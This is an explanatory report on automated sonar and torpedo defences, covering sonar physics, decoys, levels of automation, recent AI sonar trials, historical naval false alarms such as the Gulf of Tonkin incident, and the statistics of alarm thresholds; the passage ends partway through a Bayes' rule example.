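# Automated sonar, torpedo decoys and the risk of escalation at sea

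## Sonar contacts, torpedo defences and what counts as escalation

Warships and submarines find each other under water mainly with sonar, equipment that uses sound to detect objects. Light and radio waves fade within a short distance in seawater, and no other form of energy travels as far in the ocean with as little loss as sound, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ASW Systems*, a teaching text on anti-submarine warfare. An active sonar sends out a pulse of sound, a "ping", and receives the echo. The delay gives the distance to the object, but the ping also reveals the ship that sent it.

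Passive sonar detects the noise other vessels make and emits no sound of its own. An array of underwater microphones (hydrophones) picks up the noise, and software sorts it by direction and frequency. The frequencies indicate a good deal about what a vessel is and what it is doing. Distance is harder to determine, because a quiet vessel nearby and a loud one far away can look much the same on a single bearing.

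What either kind of sonar reports is a contact: anything that might be an object, before anyone knows what it is.

### Why so many contacts are doubtful

The speed of sound in seawater changes with temperature and depth, and a boundary that sound crosses poorly can form where warmer and colder water meet. A ship with its sonar on the hull may miss a submarine below this "layer" except at short range, so some ships tow a second sonar deep enough to get under it. Sound also bounces off the seabed, so the crew of a ship with a towed array may need further analysis to work out where a signal came from. Designers shield the hull sonar from the noise of the ship's own machinery, but the shielding leaves a blind arc astern.

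Animals and wrecks can also be mistaken for submarines. Whales call and return echoes, and a dense shoal of fish can reflect a ping as a solid object would. A wreck's steel hull reflects sonar too, and it disturbs the earth's magnetic field, which is one of the few things an aircraft crew can measure to check a sonar contact.

A ping scatters off the water around the ship as well, and this reverberation can drown the echo that matters. For that case the Federation of American Scientists gives the reach of an active sonar, in decibels, as

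$$\text{FOM} = SL + TS - RL - DT$$

FOM, the figure of merit, is how much the sound can fade on its way out and back before the echo is lost. SL is the loudness of the ping, TS is how strongly the target reflects it, and RL is the level of the reverberation. A louder ping does not help, because RL rises with SL. The term left to adjust is DT, the detection threshold, which is how far a signal must stand out before the sonar displays it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (alarms when no threat is present) but misses more real targets. A fleet can calculate how many of each to expect, but no setting eliminates both.

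### Torpedoes and the means of defeating them

Modern torpedoes carry their own small sonar. *Towed Acoustic Countermeasures for Defending Acoustic Homing Torpedoes* (George, Sinchu and colleagues, 2019), a paper from an Indian naval laboratory, explains that some torpedoes follow a ship's noise, some send pings and follow the echoes, and some switch between the two. Many also trail a wire through which the submarine that fired them can send corrections. The US Navy inventors Whitfield and Brutzman write in their patent, *Digital signal processor based torpedo counter-measure*, that torpedoes are faster and more agile than any ship or submarine, and that their sonar uses high frequencies, which give fine detail but do not carry far. A target cannot count on outrunning the torpedo, so its crew tries to stay out of the sonar's range or make the ship seem to be somewhere else.

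Deceiving the torpedo until it runs out of energy is called soft kill, and physically destroying it is hard kill.

Most soft kill relies on decoys, devices that imitate a ship or submarine so that a torpedo or sonar follows them instead. A ship can tow a decoy on a cable that powers it for as long as needed, or launch one and leave it behind. In The War Zone's *The Shadowy World Of Submarine And Ship-Launched Torpedo Countermeasures*, the retired US Navy sonarman Aaron Amick says the batteries in launched devices last between six and 45 minutes. Some of these devices hover at a set depth, others move away from the vessel that launched them, and the simplest make enough noise to hide it.

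Many decoys also answer an incoming ping automatically with a counter-pulse, a sound that imitates or masks the true echo. Naval texts use the terms "echo repeater" and "jammer". In Whitfield and Brutzman's design, the decoy's processor checks whether a received signal is a torpedo's ping or background noise. If it is a ping, the processor estimates how the torpedo is moving and sends back a pulse that resembles the echo of a fleeing target. Nobody approves the individual pulses, so a person who launches such a decoy has in effect approved everything it will transmit until the battery dies.

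George and colleagues tested their towed decoy at sea against several types of torpedo. Their sonar displays show a torpedo's track bending away from the ship after the crew switched on the decoy. The researchers do not report how often the decoy failed, so the trials show that the method can work but not how reliably.

Torpedo designers have responded to decoys with decoy rejection, software that tells real targets from decoys. For instance, a torpedo may check whether its target moves as a ship would. Sonar crews also have to tell real targets from decoys, and Chinese researchers are among those applying machine learning to this problem.

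Hard kill mostly means an anti-torpedo torpedo, a small, fast weapon that a ship fires at the incoming one. The American record does not support Amick's view that such weapons were making conventional torpedoes obsolete. The US Navy's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, a budget document for fiscal 2020, lists an interceptor of this kind alongside a towed decoy, a torpedo warning system (sensors and software that listen for an incoming torpedo and alert the crew) and a separate acoustic device. The Navy had already suspended the interceptor and its warning system in September 2018 and planned to remove them from five aircraft carriers, according to The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers*.

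The War Zone later reported that the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had found that the warning system showed only "some capability" to spot threats and often reported torpedoes that were not there. Nobody had tested whether the interceptor could destroy a torpedo. *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*, an entry in DOT&E's annual report, says that in October 2017 unreliable targets, test equipment and interceptor hardware kept the Navy from following the approved test plan. The Navy completed three runs, which helps explain why there was still so little evidence.

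### From sound to response

Five steps lie between the first sound and a decoy in the water: detect, classify, locate, decide, respond. Software and people share them unevenly.

Software already does most of the detection. It separates the incoming sound into beams, compares each beam with the background and displays whatever crosses the threshold. According to DOT&E, software on the American carriers turned data from a towed array and the ship's radar into tracks and alerts, and sent them to duplicate consoles, one on the bridge and one in the combat direction centre. People watch the screens, which is tiring because some displays show so many frequencies and directions at once that operators go through them a few beams at a time.

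Classifying a contact means identifying what it is. For most of sonar's history, skilled operators did this by ear and by eye, with software preparing the display. Most of the new AI is used for classification, because a model trained on recordings can compare a sound with far more examples than an operator can remember.

A ship may have to turn to locate a contact, because a towed array is a straight line of hydrophones and cannot distinguish left from right. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, a ship on course 045 degrees detects a contact 30 degrees to the left or right of its bow, so the true bearing is either 015 or 075. The ship turns to course 135 and detects the contact again, now 60 degrees off the bow, so the bearing is either 075 or 195. Only 075 fits both readings, provided the contact has not moved much between them. A computer can do this arithmetic easily,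 but the turn takes time, and with a torpedo in the water the crew may have to respond before it knows which bearing is correct.

Navies have mostly kept a person involved in the decision. In George and colleagues' account, an operator enables the decoys once the sonars have detected and classified a torpedo. The carrier system had a "fire enable switch", according to DOT&E's entry for fiscal 2016, which suggests that a launch required a person to act. That person works under rules of engagement, a state's orders to its forces on when and how they may use force.

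Having a person at this step does not always prevent errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD)* describes an operational test of an earlier American system in which the test director refused to allow a patch, believing it would corrupt the data. Without the patch, the software raised more false alerts than its requirement permitted, and the crew, who made the decision to fire, relied on them and fired weapons in error.

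The machine's role grows again in the response itself. George and colleagues' decoy can use its sensor readings to switch between imitating the ship's noise and answering pings, or the operator can select the mode. The Italian firm Leonardo makes a submarine launcher that also recommends an evasion course.

There are three degrees of automation. With *advice to an operator*, software flags a contact or recommends a response, and nothing leaves the ship until a person acts. With *action under supervision*, the machine carries out the response while a person watches and can stop or override it. An example is a towed decoy that picks its own mode with an operator at the console. With *action without asking*, the machine responds before anyone has reviewed the alarm. Amick describes several products capable of this, including SUBSCUT, a submarine decoy that can deploy automatically when the submarine's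 sensors detect a torpedo, and Russia's Paket-E/NK, which can raise the alert, calculate the torpedo's path and launch an interceptor.

The same equipment can work at more than one of these levels. Leonardo's launcher, for example, can fire manually or automatically, so its degree of automation depends on how the crew has set it and on which of the five steps is being considered.

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

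A conflict escalates when it grows more violent or draws in more forces, places or weapons. Analysts classify escalation by what people ordered and what they intended.

Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an error. On 1 July 2016 the crew of a Taiwanese corvette launched an anti-ship missile by mistake during a drill in port. The missile hit a Taiwanese fishing boat and killed the captain. This was the kind of accident that can lead to escalation, but no fighting with China followed.

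Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that the other side sees as more serious than intended. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to signal that it should surface. People on board later said the captain thought war might already have begun.

Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly takes a step that makes a conflict more serious. A plausible example is Ukraine's attack on a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the Black Sea in December 2025, using a Sea Baby underwater drone. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, O'Connor (2026) reports it as the first loss of the undersea drone age. The attack was intentional, but how far it widened a war already in its fourth year is debatable.

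Anyone setting limits on a torpedo defence needs different remedies for accidental and inadvertent escalation. If a ship launches decoys or an interceptor at a whale, its detection or classification has failed, and better software may help. If the crew correctly classifies a foreign submarine and responds as planned, but the submarine's captain mistakes the response for the start of an attack, a better classifier would not help. The danger is greatest with counterfire, which means firing a weapon at the suspected origin of an attack, because a mistake sends a weapon towards people who may have done nothing.

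### What navies are trying in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent recent trial took place near Hawaii in July 2026, during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC). Lockheed Martin (2026) fitted two US Navy MH-60R helicopters with SensorMAX, a machine-learning system that monitors sound from sonobuoys, the small floating sonars that aircraft drop into the sea. The company says the system helped the crews identify targets and let them handle eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as before. Staff on the ground could label a new sound, retrain the model in under five minutes and send the update to the helicopter in flight. Military Times (2026) based its report of the trial on the company's release.

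All these are the maker's claims. The one that sounds most like a test result is from Richard Whitfield, a Lockheed Martin engineer, who said that SensorMAX had cut seven and a half minutes from the initial detection phase, when the company had expected about five. Fabey's *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise* makes clear that this was in an earlier experiment against a standard training target. For RIMPAC itself, Whitfield said only that initial identification went better than expected. Lockheed Martin's release gives no count of false alarms or missed submarines, so the value of faster detection is hard to judge. Whitfield considers the system ready for operations, while US Navy officials are not discussing immediate plans for it.

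SensorMAX advises an operator. New Atlas' *US Navy and Lockheed Martin test AI sonar system at RIMPAC 2026* describes it as a co-pilot for now and autonomous submarine hunting as a long-term possibility. Lockheed Martin advertises a shorter time from detection to engagement. A crew could equally use the minutes saved to check the contact rather than engage sooner, and that choice will depend more on its orders than on the software.

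In December, the Royal Navy (2025) unveiled plans for Atlantic Bastion, a programme to connect ships, submarines, aircraft and uncrewed vessels through AI-powered acoustic detection and join them to a "digital targeting web", so that commanders can make and carry out targeting decisions faster. In April, the Royal Navy (2026) reported on four months of demonstrations by small and medium-sized firms, with seabed sensors, uncrewed boats towing arrays, drones carrying sonobuoys, and gliders. All the equipment had to be commercially available already.

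The first phase, Atlantic Net, is a surveillance network of sensors and uncrewed craft meant to give British warships and submarines earlier warning. The Ministry of Defence announced a framework agreement for the network with Ocean Infinity Solutions in a release of 10 November, *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026). The Royal Navy is to direct the service. Contractors are to own and operate the equipment under naval oversight, according to UA.News' *Royal Navy develops anti-submarine warfare service*, which relays a UK Defence Journal report.

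Press reports have linked these plans to the SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider built by the German company Helsing (2025). It runs software called Lura, a model trained on ocean sound much as a language model is trained on text. Helsing claims that Lura can detect sounds ten times quieter than other AI models can, works up to 40 times faster than human operators and can distinguish individual vessels of the same class. It also claims that the gliders patrol for up to three months, detecting, classifying and reporting contacts by themselves, and that one person ashore can monitor hundreds of them. The announcement includes no test data for these claims.

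It is unclear whether the Royal Navy has bought the gliders. Naval Technology wrote that they would "soon support" it and two allied navies, but Helsing mentioned only interest from several navies and a demonstration at Portsmouth. Rozouvan reports in *Helsing to produce SG-1 Fathom underwater glider at UK Resilience Factory* that the company will build them at a plant in Plymouth, which opened in November 2025. Ocean Infinity is one of Helsing's partners, but the ministry's announcement does not mention Lura or the gliders.

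Helsing describes the gliders as only listening and reporting, which in principle leaves the decision and the response to people elsewhere. But experts whom O'Connor interviewed point to the physical limits on communicating with an underwater craft at a distance, and a glider that cannot send everything it hears has to classify sounds on board. The officer ashore then receives the glider's classification, perhaps late and without all the sound it was based on.

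None of these accounts reports an AI sonar system starting an exchange of fire. The OECD's *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Lura as a hazard because of possible misidentification or malfunction, but records no incident. The entry covers only Lura and relies on press coverage from May 2025, before Helsing had deployed the system. Navies also publish little about encounters between submarines, so a near miss could easily have gone unreported.

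## Underwater false alarms and missed attacks in naval history

The best-documented underwater false alarm took place on the night of 4 August 1964 in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam. The crews of two American destroyers, USS Maddox and USS Turner Joy, spent more than two hours firing at radar contacts and turning away from what they believed were torpedoes. The next day, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in response. The evidence now strongly suggests there was no attack.

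The two most important records are the action report from the USS Maddox and a study for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, by one of its historians, Hanyok. The ship's captain, Commander Herbert Ogier, signed the report, Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 August 1964* (1964), three weeks later. Hanyok's study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, drew on 122 intelligence reports and translations, whereas the agency had used fifteen to support its official version.

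### Why the crews expected an attack

Maddox was in the gulf to collect radio and radar signals from the North Vietnamese coast. South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast in an American-planned programme, and the North Vietnamese connected the ship with the raids. It is undisputed that three of their torpedo boats attacked Maddox on the afternoon of 2 August. The crew drove them off with gunfire and help from carrier aircraft.

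Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from Maddox, warned his superiors the same day that North Vietnam now considered itself at war with the United States and would attack American forces on sight. His message is among the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Formerly Classified Documents from 2 August*. The Navy sent him back with a second destroyer, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the ships to try to destroy anyone who attacked them in international waters.

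At 18:15 on 4 August a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, issued a top-priority alert about a possible naval operation against the patrol that night. Twenty-five minutes later the post described the operation as imminent. The Marines had intercepted only the first part of an order telling some boats to prepare for "military operations". The order named no target, and Hanyok points out that the Vietnamese phrase translated as "military operations" can also mean a long voyage. Navy analysts in the Philippines had the same message and thought it was about refuelling a damaged boat. They gave their version a lower priority, so it went out some two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

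The Navy analysts were closer to the truth. Two of the boats were damaged and needed a tow, and Phu Bai itself reported this at 21:40, about a minute after Turner Joy opened fire. Herrick did not know that the alert was one unit's interpretation of a fragment, and he passed it up the chain of command as information that an attack was imminent.

### What the radar operators saw

The night was moonless, with thunderstorms in the area and waves of up to six feet. Turner Joy's captain, Barnhart (1964), reported in *USS Turner Joy Action Report for Gulf of Tonkin 4 August 1964* that the crew had replaced a broken part in the ship's main fire-control radar with one made from plastic and the top of a breathing-apparatus canister. Barnhart wrote that the repair worked acceptably at long range but only marginally inside 2,500 yards.

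From 19:41 Maddox's operators tracked contacts about 40 miles to the north-east, some apparently moving at more than 30 knots. Turner Joy's operators did not see them because they had tuned their radar to short range to keep station in the dark. Ogier thought he could see boats so far away because of "ducting", in which a temperature inversion in the lower air traps radar waves and carries them much further than usual. But Maddox's radar also showed aircraft that night, which Herrick suspected were echoes from land.

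At 21:11 Maddox and Turner Joy both picked up a contact 13 miles to the east. Maddox's crew thought it was four boats, and Turner Joy's thought it was three. Aircraft flew to the spot and found nothing. At 21:34 another contact appeared 9,800 yards from Maddox, closing at 35 to 40 knots, while Turner Joy's radar locked on to something nearer that seemed to be moving at 50 knots. Turner Joy opened fire at 21:39.

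Maddox's contact then seemed to turn sharply away. The officers inferred that it had launched a torpedo, because the boats on 2 August had turned like that after launching theirs. Hanyok puts the turn at about 6,200 yards from the destroyers. North Vietnamese instructions called for launching at under 1,000 yards, and a torpedo fired at a moving ship from six times that distance would have had little chance of hitting.

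### How Maddox's sonar produced 26 torpedoes

At almost the same time, Maddox's sonar operator heard a noise to the north-east. The noise appears in the action report as "classified torpedo", with no indication of who classified it. According to Hanyok, the operator reported only a noise, and officers in the combat information centre, where the crew brings the sensor reports together, decided that it was a torpedo. If so, the officers had used the turn in the radar track to interpret the noise, and the two were not the separate pieces of evidence they appeared to be.

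When a torpedo came from behind the beam, the standard drill was to turn away and steady on a course 30 degrees short of directly away from it. Maddox did this at about 30 knots with the rudders hard over. The rudders reflected the noise of the ship's own propellers into the sonar, where it sounded like a torpedo's fast propellers. The operators reported another torpedo, and the ship turned again.

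Ogier noted that his sonar crew had trained at 15 to 20 knots and did not know how the ship sounded in hard turns at 30. He also wrote that the crew went on evading, "not feeling it appropriate to question the source" of the sounds while in action. Evading was sensible for any single alarm, since an unnecessary turn does little harm and a torpedo can sink the ship, but each turn made the noise that set off the next alarm.

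Accounts differ on how many torpedoes the crew reported. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Gulf of Tonkin Incident (Part 2)* gives 22, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf* gives 26. The action report settles the question. In it, Maddox's captain, Ogier, counted "at least 26", all on the ship's sonar, but considered only the first three valid. He attributed the others, at least 23 in a single night, to internal noise, low-flying aircraft, the rudders and possibly the sound of patrol boats. If Hanyok is right, the first three were false as well.

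Herrick later said instead that the sonar's outgoing beam had echoed off the rudders. That does not fit Ogier's statement that the sonar was in passive mode, so propeller noise is the better explanation.

Turner Joy's sonar operators heard no torpedo all night. Ogier added that the same type of sonar had missed torpedoes in exercises when they were known to have passed close by. If this sonar often misses real torpedoes, hearing nothing on it is only weak evidence that there were none.

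The radar contacts, meanwhile, came from all directions, lasted a few sweeps and vanished. Turner Joy's captain tried to ram one. The ships fired 249 five-inch shells, including 24 star shells for illumination, and 123 three-inch shells, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Commander James Stockdale, a Navy pilot, flew low over the area for more than 90 minutes and saw no boats. Although there were no torpedoes, the response endangered American aircraft. As many as 16 aircraft were overhead at once, and Ogier listed mid-air collisions and hits on low-flying American aircraft among the dangers.

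### The doubting cable and the air strikes

Herrick questioned his crew and reviewed the evening's events. At 01:27 he cabled that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful, that freak weather effects and overeager sonarmen might account for many of them, and that no one on Maddox had seen a boat. He ended: "Suggest complete evaluation before any further action taken." The message reached Washington, twelve hours behind, at 13:27 on 4 August.

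By about 14:00 President Lyndon Johnson had approved a retaliatory strike. It is unclear how much he knew of Herrick's doubts. According to DocsTeach, an archive teaching site, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not report them to Johnson. Hanyok writes that Johnson demanded verification because officials were starting to voice doubts openly. Both accounts could be true, since Herrick was not the only one with doubts.

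At 02:48 Herrick partly reversed himself. He was now certain the original ambush was real, although the rest remained confusing, and he cited witnesses who had seen lights pass near Maddox. Later that afternoon, Washington time, McNamara asked Admiral Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp said there was a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the strike order until they had a definite indication of what had happened.

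An intercepted message seemed to confirm the attack. In the NSA's translation, a North Vietnamese unit reported shooting down two aircraft and "sacrificing" two ships. Sharp said this "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara and the Joint Chiefs listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of which came from this translation.

Hanyok gives several reasons to doubt the translation as an account of the battle. The North Vietnamese had logged the message for sending at 22:42, about an hour after the shooting began. Someone first had to write it, encode it by hand and send it to headquarters, so its contents dated from about when the destroyers opened fire and could hardly describe the battle. The NSA also appears to have joined two separate messages into one. The Navy's field station had translated the loss as two "comrades", which would fit the casualties of 2 August.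 Hanyok could not establish how "comrades" became "ships".

The aircraft took off on the morning of 5 August and hit torpedo-boat bases and an oil depot. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two of them. One pilot died and the other was captured. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let the president "take all necessary measures" against armed attack and further aggression. Two senators voted against it.

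It is unclear how much the sonar error contributed to the Vietnam War. Officials had already drafted a resolution like the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in June 1964 and shelved it until a better moment. The false alarm gave them an occasion to seek one, but they might well have found another without it.

Six weeks later, on 18 September, the destroyers Morton and Edwards were on the same kind of patrol when they fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military began preparing another retaliatory strike. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search of the area, which found no debris or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. He already had his resolution by then, so the search may not have been the only reason. Herrick had proposed much the same check in August, when he suggested looking for wreckage in the morning.

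### The case that there was an attack

Some of the officers involved never accepted that the ships had been shooting at nothing. The fullest statement of their case is a 2010 article in Proceedings by Lloyd Vasey, who was chief of staff to the commander of the Seventh Fleet in 1964. He relies on witnesses, including four men on Turner Joy who said they saw a torpedo wake pass about 300 feet away, on the bearing Maddox had just reported. Signalmen reported a searchlight. Four sailors said they saw the outline of a boat, and they sketched something like a North Vietnamese P-4 torpedo boat, although none of them had seen a picture of one. Two pilots reported gun flashes and a boat's wake.

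The torpedo wake is probably the best of this evidence, because some of the men who reported it had seen torpedo wakes before. But Maddox had just warned them that a torpedo was coming, so they were looking for a wake, at night, from a ship in a hard turn. Barnhart's crew followed the same procedure after two later warnings and saw no wake. These facts make it more plausible that the four men were mistaken, but do not prove it.

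The searchlight evidence is also inconsistent. Ogier placed the light about ten miles due north. Richard Bacino, a signalman on Turner Joy, put it at two to five thousand yards, at most a quarter of that distance, in a signed statement included in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tonkin Gulf Incidents of 2-4 August 1964*. The carrier Ticonderoga reported that its airmen had seen no vessels or wakes except those of the two destroyers.

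Vasey also describes a chart on which a staff officer, Andy Kerr, combined the tracks and contacts from both ships. Kerr found that they matched remarkably well, and he argued that two ships in different positions would seldom pick up the same false contact. The two crews were not working independently, which weakens this argument. They were exchanging reports by radio, at times too quickly for anyone to log, and Turner Joy's officer certified that the entries for 21:33 to 21:35, just before the ship opened fire, were doubtful.

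McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that a captured North Vietnamese officer had named the commander of the boats that attacked on 2 August, and that the same name appeared in intelligence about 4 August. According to Hanyok, this commander had stayed behind to supervise the recovery of his damaged boats. An NSA summary described him meeting the enemy on 4 August, but the original message was an instruction about what to do if they met.

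The strongest evidence against an attack on 4 August is the near absence of North Vietnamese signals in American intercepts from that night. On 2 August American listeners had picked up orders from shore, position reports and radio traffic between the boats. On 4 August they intercepted radar signals and reports of the destroyers' position until the afternoon. During the supposed battle that night they picked up no orders to attack, no radio traffic between attacking boats and no North Vietnamese radar, although the attackers would have had to find two darkened ships far out at sea. The one position report they intercepted was wrong by some 80 miles. To reach the place where Maddox first detected them, torpedo boats from their usual base would have had to travel about 40 per cent faster than their top speed. A North Vietnamese naval station's 6 August summary of the recent fighting covered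 2 and 5 August but reported nothing for the 4th.

The lack of intercepted signals about an attack is stronger evidence than the silence on Turner Joy's sonar, because the same listeners had detected a real attack two days earlier. Louis Giles, an NSA official, later disputed Hanyok's charge that the agency had skewed its reporting. In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, Hanyok (2006) replied that the eyewitnesses had contradicted one another from the start. The two disagree mainly about how the agency treated the evidence.

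### Sweden, the Falklands and HMS Oxley

Sweden's submarine hunts also began with a real intruder, a Soviet submarine that ran aground near the Karlskrona naval base in October 1981. A year later the Swedish navy spent weeks using depth charges and mines against suspected submarines at Hårsfjärden, south of Stockholm, but brought none to the surface. A parliamentary commission blamed the Soviet Union in 1983, and the government protested to Moscow. In 1995 a second commission still thought there had been intrusions but found the evidence too weak to say who was responsible.

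By then the navy was also relying on underwater recordings, and the grounding had made a submarine the natural explanation for any odd noise. Investigators traced some of the suspicious sounds to swimming mink. The biologists Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg linked another, a crackling noise, to herring releasing gas bubbles. These findings explain those recordings, but not every sighting from the period, and certainly not the submarine that ran aground.

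In the Falklands War of 1982, the British both acted on false alarms and missed real attacks. They knew that an Argentine submarine, the San Luis, was at sea, and their ships and helicopters attacked many contacts without ever hitting it. Some of those contacts were whales, and a crewman on the frigate HMS Brilliant recorded in his diary that whales had been killed this way. The San Luis fired torpedoes at British warships, but the torpedoes failed, apparently for technical reasons, and at least some of the ships' crews seem not to have known that they were under attack. One torpedo may have struck the decoy that HMS Arrow was towing.

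With a real submarine in the area, attacking a doubtful contact was defensible. But each attack used up weapons, and the number of attacks did not measure how well the fleet was protected.

On 10 September 1939, a week into the war, the British submarine HMS Triton sank another British submarine, HMS Oxley, off Norway. Oxley had strayed out of its patrol area, and Triton met it on the surface at night. Triton's captain challenged it repeatedly by signal light and then fired a recognition grenade. He saw no valid reply and fired two torpedoes. Only two of Oxley's crew survived. An inquiry cleared Triton's captain. The sinking involved neither an animal nor a sonar fault. He had detected a real submarine and made the required checks, but they depended on a correct position and a prompt answer from the other boat.

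### Attacks that crews did not detect in time

The South Korean corvette Cheonan broke in two and sank near the sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, killing 46 of the 104 people on board. The sonar watch had reported no torpedo. A South Korean-led investigation, with experts from several other countries, concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired a torpedo that exploded beneath the hull. Its main evidence was a torpedo's propulsion section that a trawler had brought up from the seabed.

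North Korea denied any part in the sinking of the Cheonan, and some scientists questioned the physical evidence. The seismologists So Gu Kim and Yefim Gitterman argued that the explosion better matched an old South Korean mine. The recovered torpedo parts make the official finding of a North Korean torpedo attack more likely, but the dispute affects what can be learned from the case. The sonar or its operators missed the weapon if it was a torpedo, but a better torpedo warning system would have made no difference if it was a mine, because there was no approaching weapon to hear.

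Later that night the crew of another South Korean corvette, the Sokcho, fired on a fast radar contact heading north. The military afterwards judged that it had been a flock of birds. The navy had probably missed a real attack, which helps to explain why it fired on a false contact within a couple of hours.

In March 2026 a US submarine sank the Iranian frigate Dena. The sinking alone does not show whether the crew had any warning. They may have heard nothing, or heard the torpedo too late to turn or launch a decoy. A more sensitive alarm might help in the first case. In the second, the crew would need to respond faster or detect the torpedo at longer range.

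### The cases compared

These cases cannot be used to calculate how often false alarms or missed attacks occur. A crew that hears a whale, follows it for ten minutes and takes no action leaves little evidence for historians. Most recorded contacts are ones that somebody fired at or that sank a ship.

| Case | What the crew sensed | What they expected | Check that failed or worked | What followed |
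|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin, 4 August 1964 | Brief radar contacts and at least 26 suspected torpedoes | An attack that night, after a real one on 2 August and a mistaken alert | Failed: Herrick asked for a full evaluation, but a mistranslated message overrode the doubts | Air strikes and the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 18 September 1964 | Radar contacts that seemed to follow the ships | Another attack | Worked: a search found no debris or oil | No retaliation |
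| Sweden, 1980s and 1990s | Underwater sounds, some from mink and herring | Soviet submarines, after the grounding of 1981 | Worked late: biologists and investigators identified some of the sounds | Long hunts and protests to Moscow |
| Falklands, 1982 | Sonar contacts, some of them whales | An Argentine submarine, which was really there | Failed: crews could not reliably tell whales from the submarine | Wasted weapons and dead whales, while the San Luis escaped |
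| HMS Oxley, 1939 | A submarine on the surface at night | A German submarine | Failed: Oxley was out of position and gave no reply that Triton recognised | Triton sank a British submarine |
| Cheonan, 2010 | No torpedo reported before the explosion | No attack at that moment | Failed, if the cause was a torpedo; a mine would have given no such warning | 46 deaths and a continuing dispute over the cause |
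| Dena, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear whether detection or response failed | The loss of the ship |

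## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring false alarms

A navy cannot get a false-alarm rate from the historical record, so it has to choose the rate it will accept, build a system to meet it, and check at sea that the system does. Choosing the rate means setting the threshold at which the software raises an alarm.

### What a higher threshold costs

Engineers describe a threshold with two probabilities. The detection probability, $P_D$, is the chance of an alarm when a torpedo is there. The false-alarm probability, $P_{FA}$, is the chance of an alarm when there is only background noise. Both refer to a single decision about one direction at one moment.

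In the simplest textbook model, the noise varies around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and a torpedo adds a fixed amount $d$. For a threshold $t$,

$$P_{FA} = Q(t), \qquad P_D = Q(t-d)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the share of the bell curve above $x$. Take an invented torpedo with $d = 3$. With the threshold at 2, the system detects it 84% of the time and gives a false alarm in 2.3% of decisions. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to 0.13% but detection to 50%. At 4, false alarms almost disappear (0.003%), and so does the protection, because the system now misses five torpedoes in six.

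Plotting $P_D$ against $P_{FA}$ for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. To detect more torpedoes at the same false-alarm rate, a navy needs a better sensor or better processing, which in this model means a larger $d$. With $d = 5$ and a threshold of 4, the system detects 84% of torpedoes instead of 16%. Any system can detect every torpedo by sounding the alarm all the time, so a maker's detection figure means little without the matching false-alarm figure.

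A torpedo gets louder as it approaches, so raising the threshold often delays the alarm rather than preventing it. The delay gives the crew less warning.

The false-alarm probability for each check has to be tiny because the software makes so many checks. If it checks 100 directions once a second, it makes 360,000 checks an hour, and a false-alarm probability of one in 1,000 would produce 360 false alarms an hour. Designers can reduce this number by requiring several threshold crossings in a row on the same bearing. If the crossings were random and independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 2,800 hours.

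The sound of a passing ship's propeller, unlike random noise, can keep crossing the threshold for as long as the ship is near. Once the software has filtered out the random crossings, most of the remaining false alarms come from real sounds that resemble a torpedo. Raising the threshold does little to exclude the loud ones, so the system also has to classify the sounds it detects.

### Thresholds that follow the noise

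A fixed threshold that suits a calm night would cause constant alarms in a storm. Most modern detectors therefore adjust it, a method known as constant false-alarm rate. The software measures the average noise in neighbouring directions or frequencies and sets the threshold at a multiple of that average. For a common model of noise power, the multiple is

$$\alpha = N\left(P_{FA}^{-1/N} - 1\right)$$

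where $N$ is the number of neighbouring measurements. With 16 of them and a target of one false alarm per 1,000 decisions, the threshold is 8.6 times the average. If the software knew the noise level exactly, 6.9 times would do. The difference is the price of having to estimate the noise, and the ship pays it in sensitivity.

The method works when the neighbouring measurements contain the same kind of noise as the one under test, which is often not the case in a busy strait. A sudden change, such as a hard turn by the ship itself, can also raise the noise faster than the average adjusts, causing a burst of false alarms.

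Even when it works as intended, an adjusting threshold keeps the false alarm rate steady by rising with the background noise, which makes real torpedoes harder to detect. A ship in a noisy strait can log no more false alarms than it would in the open ocean, yet get much less warning of a torpedo. The crew therefore needs to see the system's current detection range for torpedoes as well as the number of alarms it has raised.

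### The same alarm in a crisis and in a war

The figures in this example are invented. Twenty ships are on alert for 30 days, or 14,400 ship-hours. Each ship's warning system gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours, so the fleet can expect 14.4 false alarms in the month. The system detects 90% of real attacks.

How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on the base rate, which is how often real attacks occur. Bayes' rule, written with expected numbers, combines the two:

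$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P_D A}{P_D A + FH}$$

Here $P_D$ is the chance of detecting an attack as a whole, $A$ is the expected number of attacks, $F$ is the number of false alarms per ship-hour and $H$ is the number of ship-hours.

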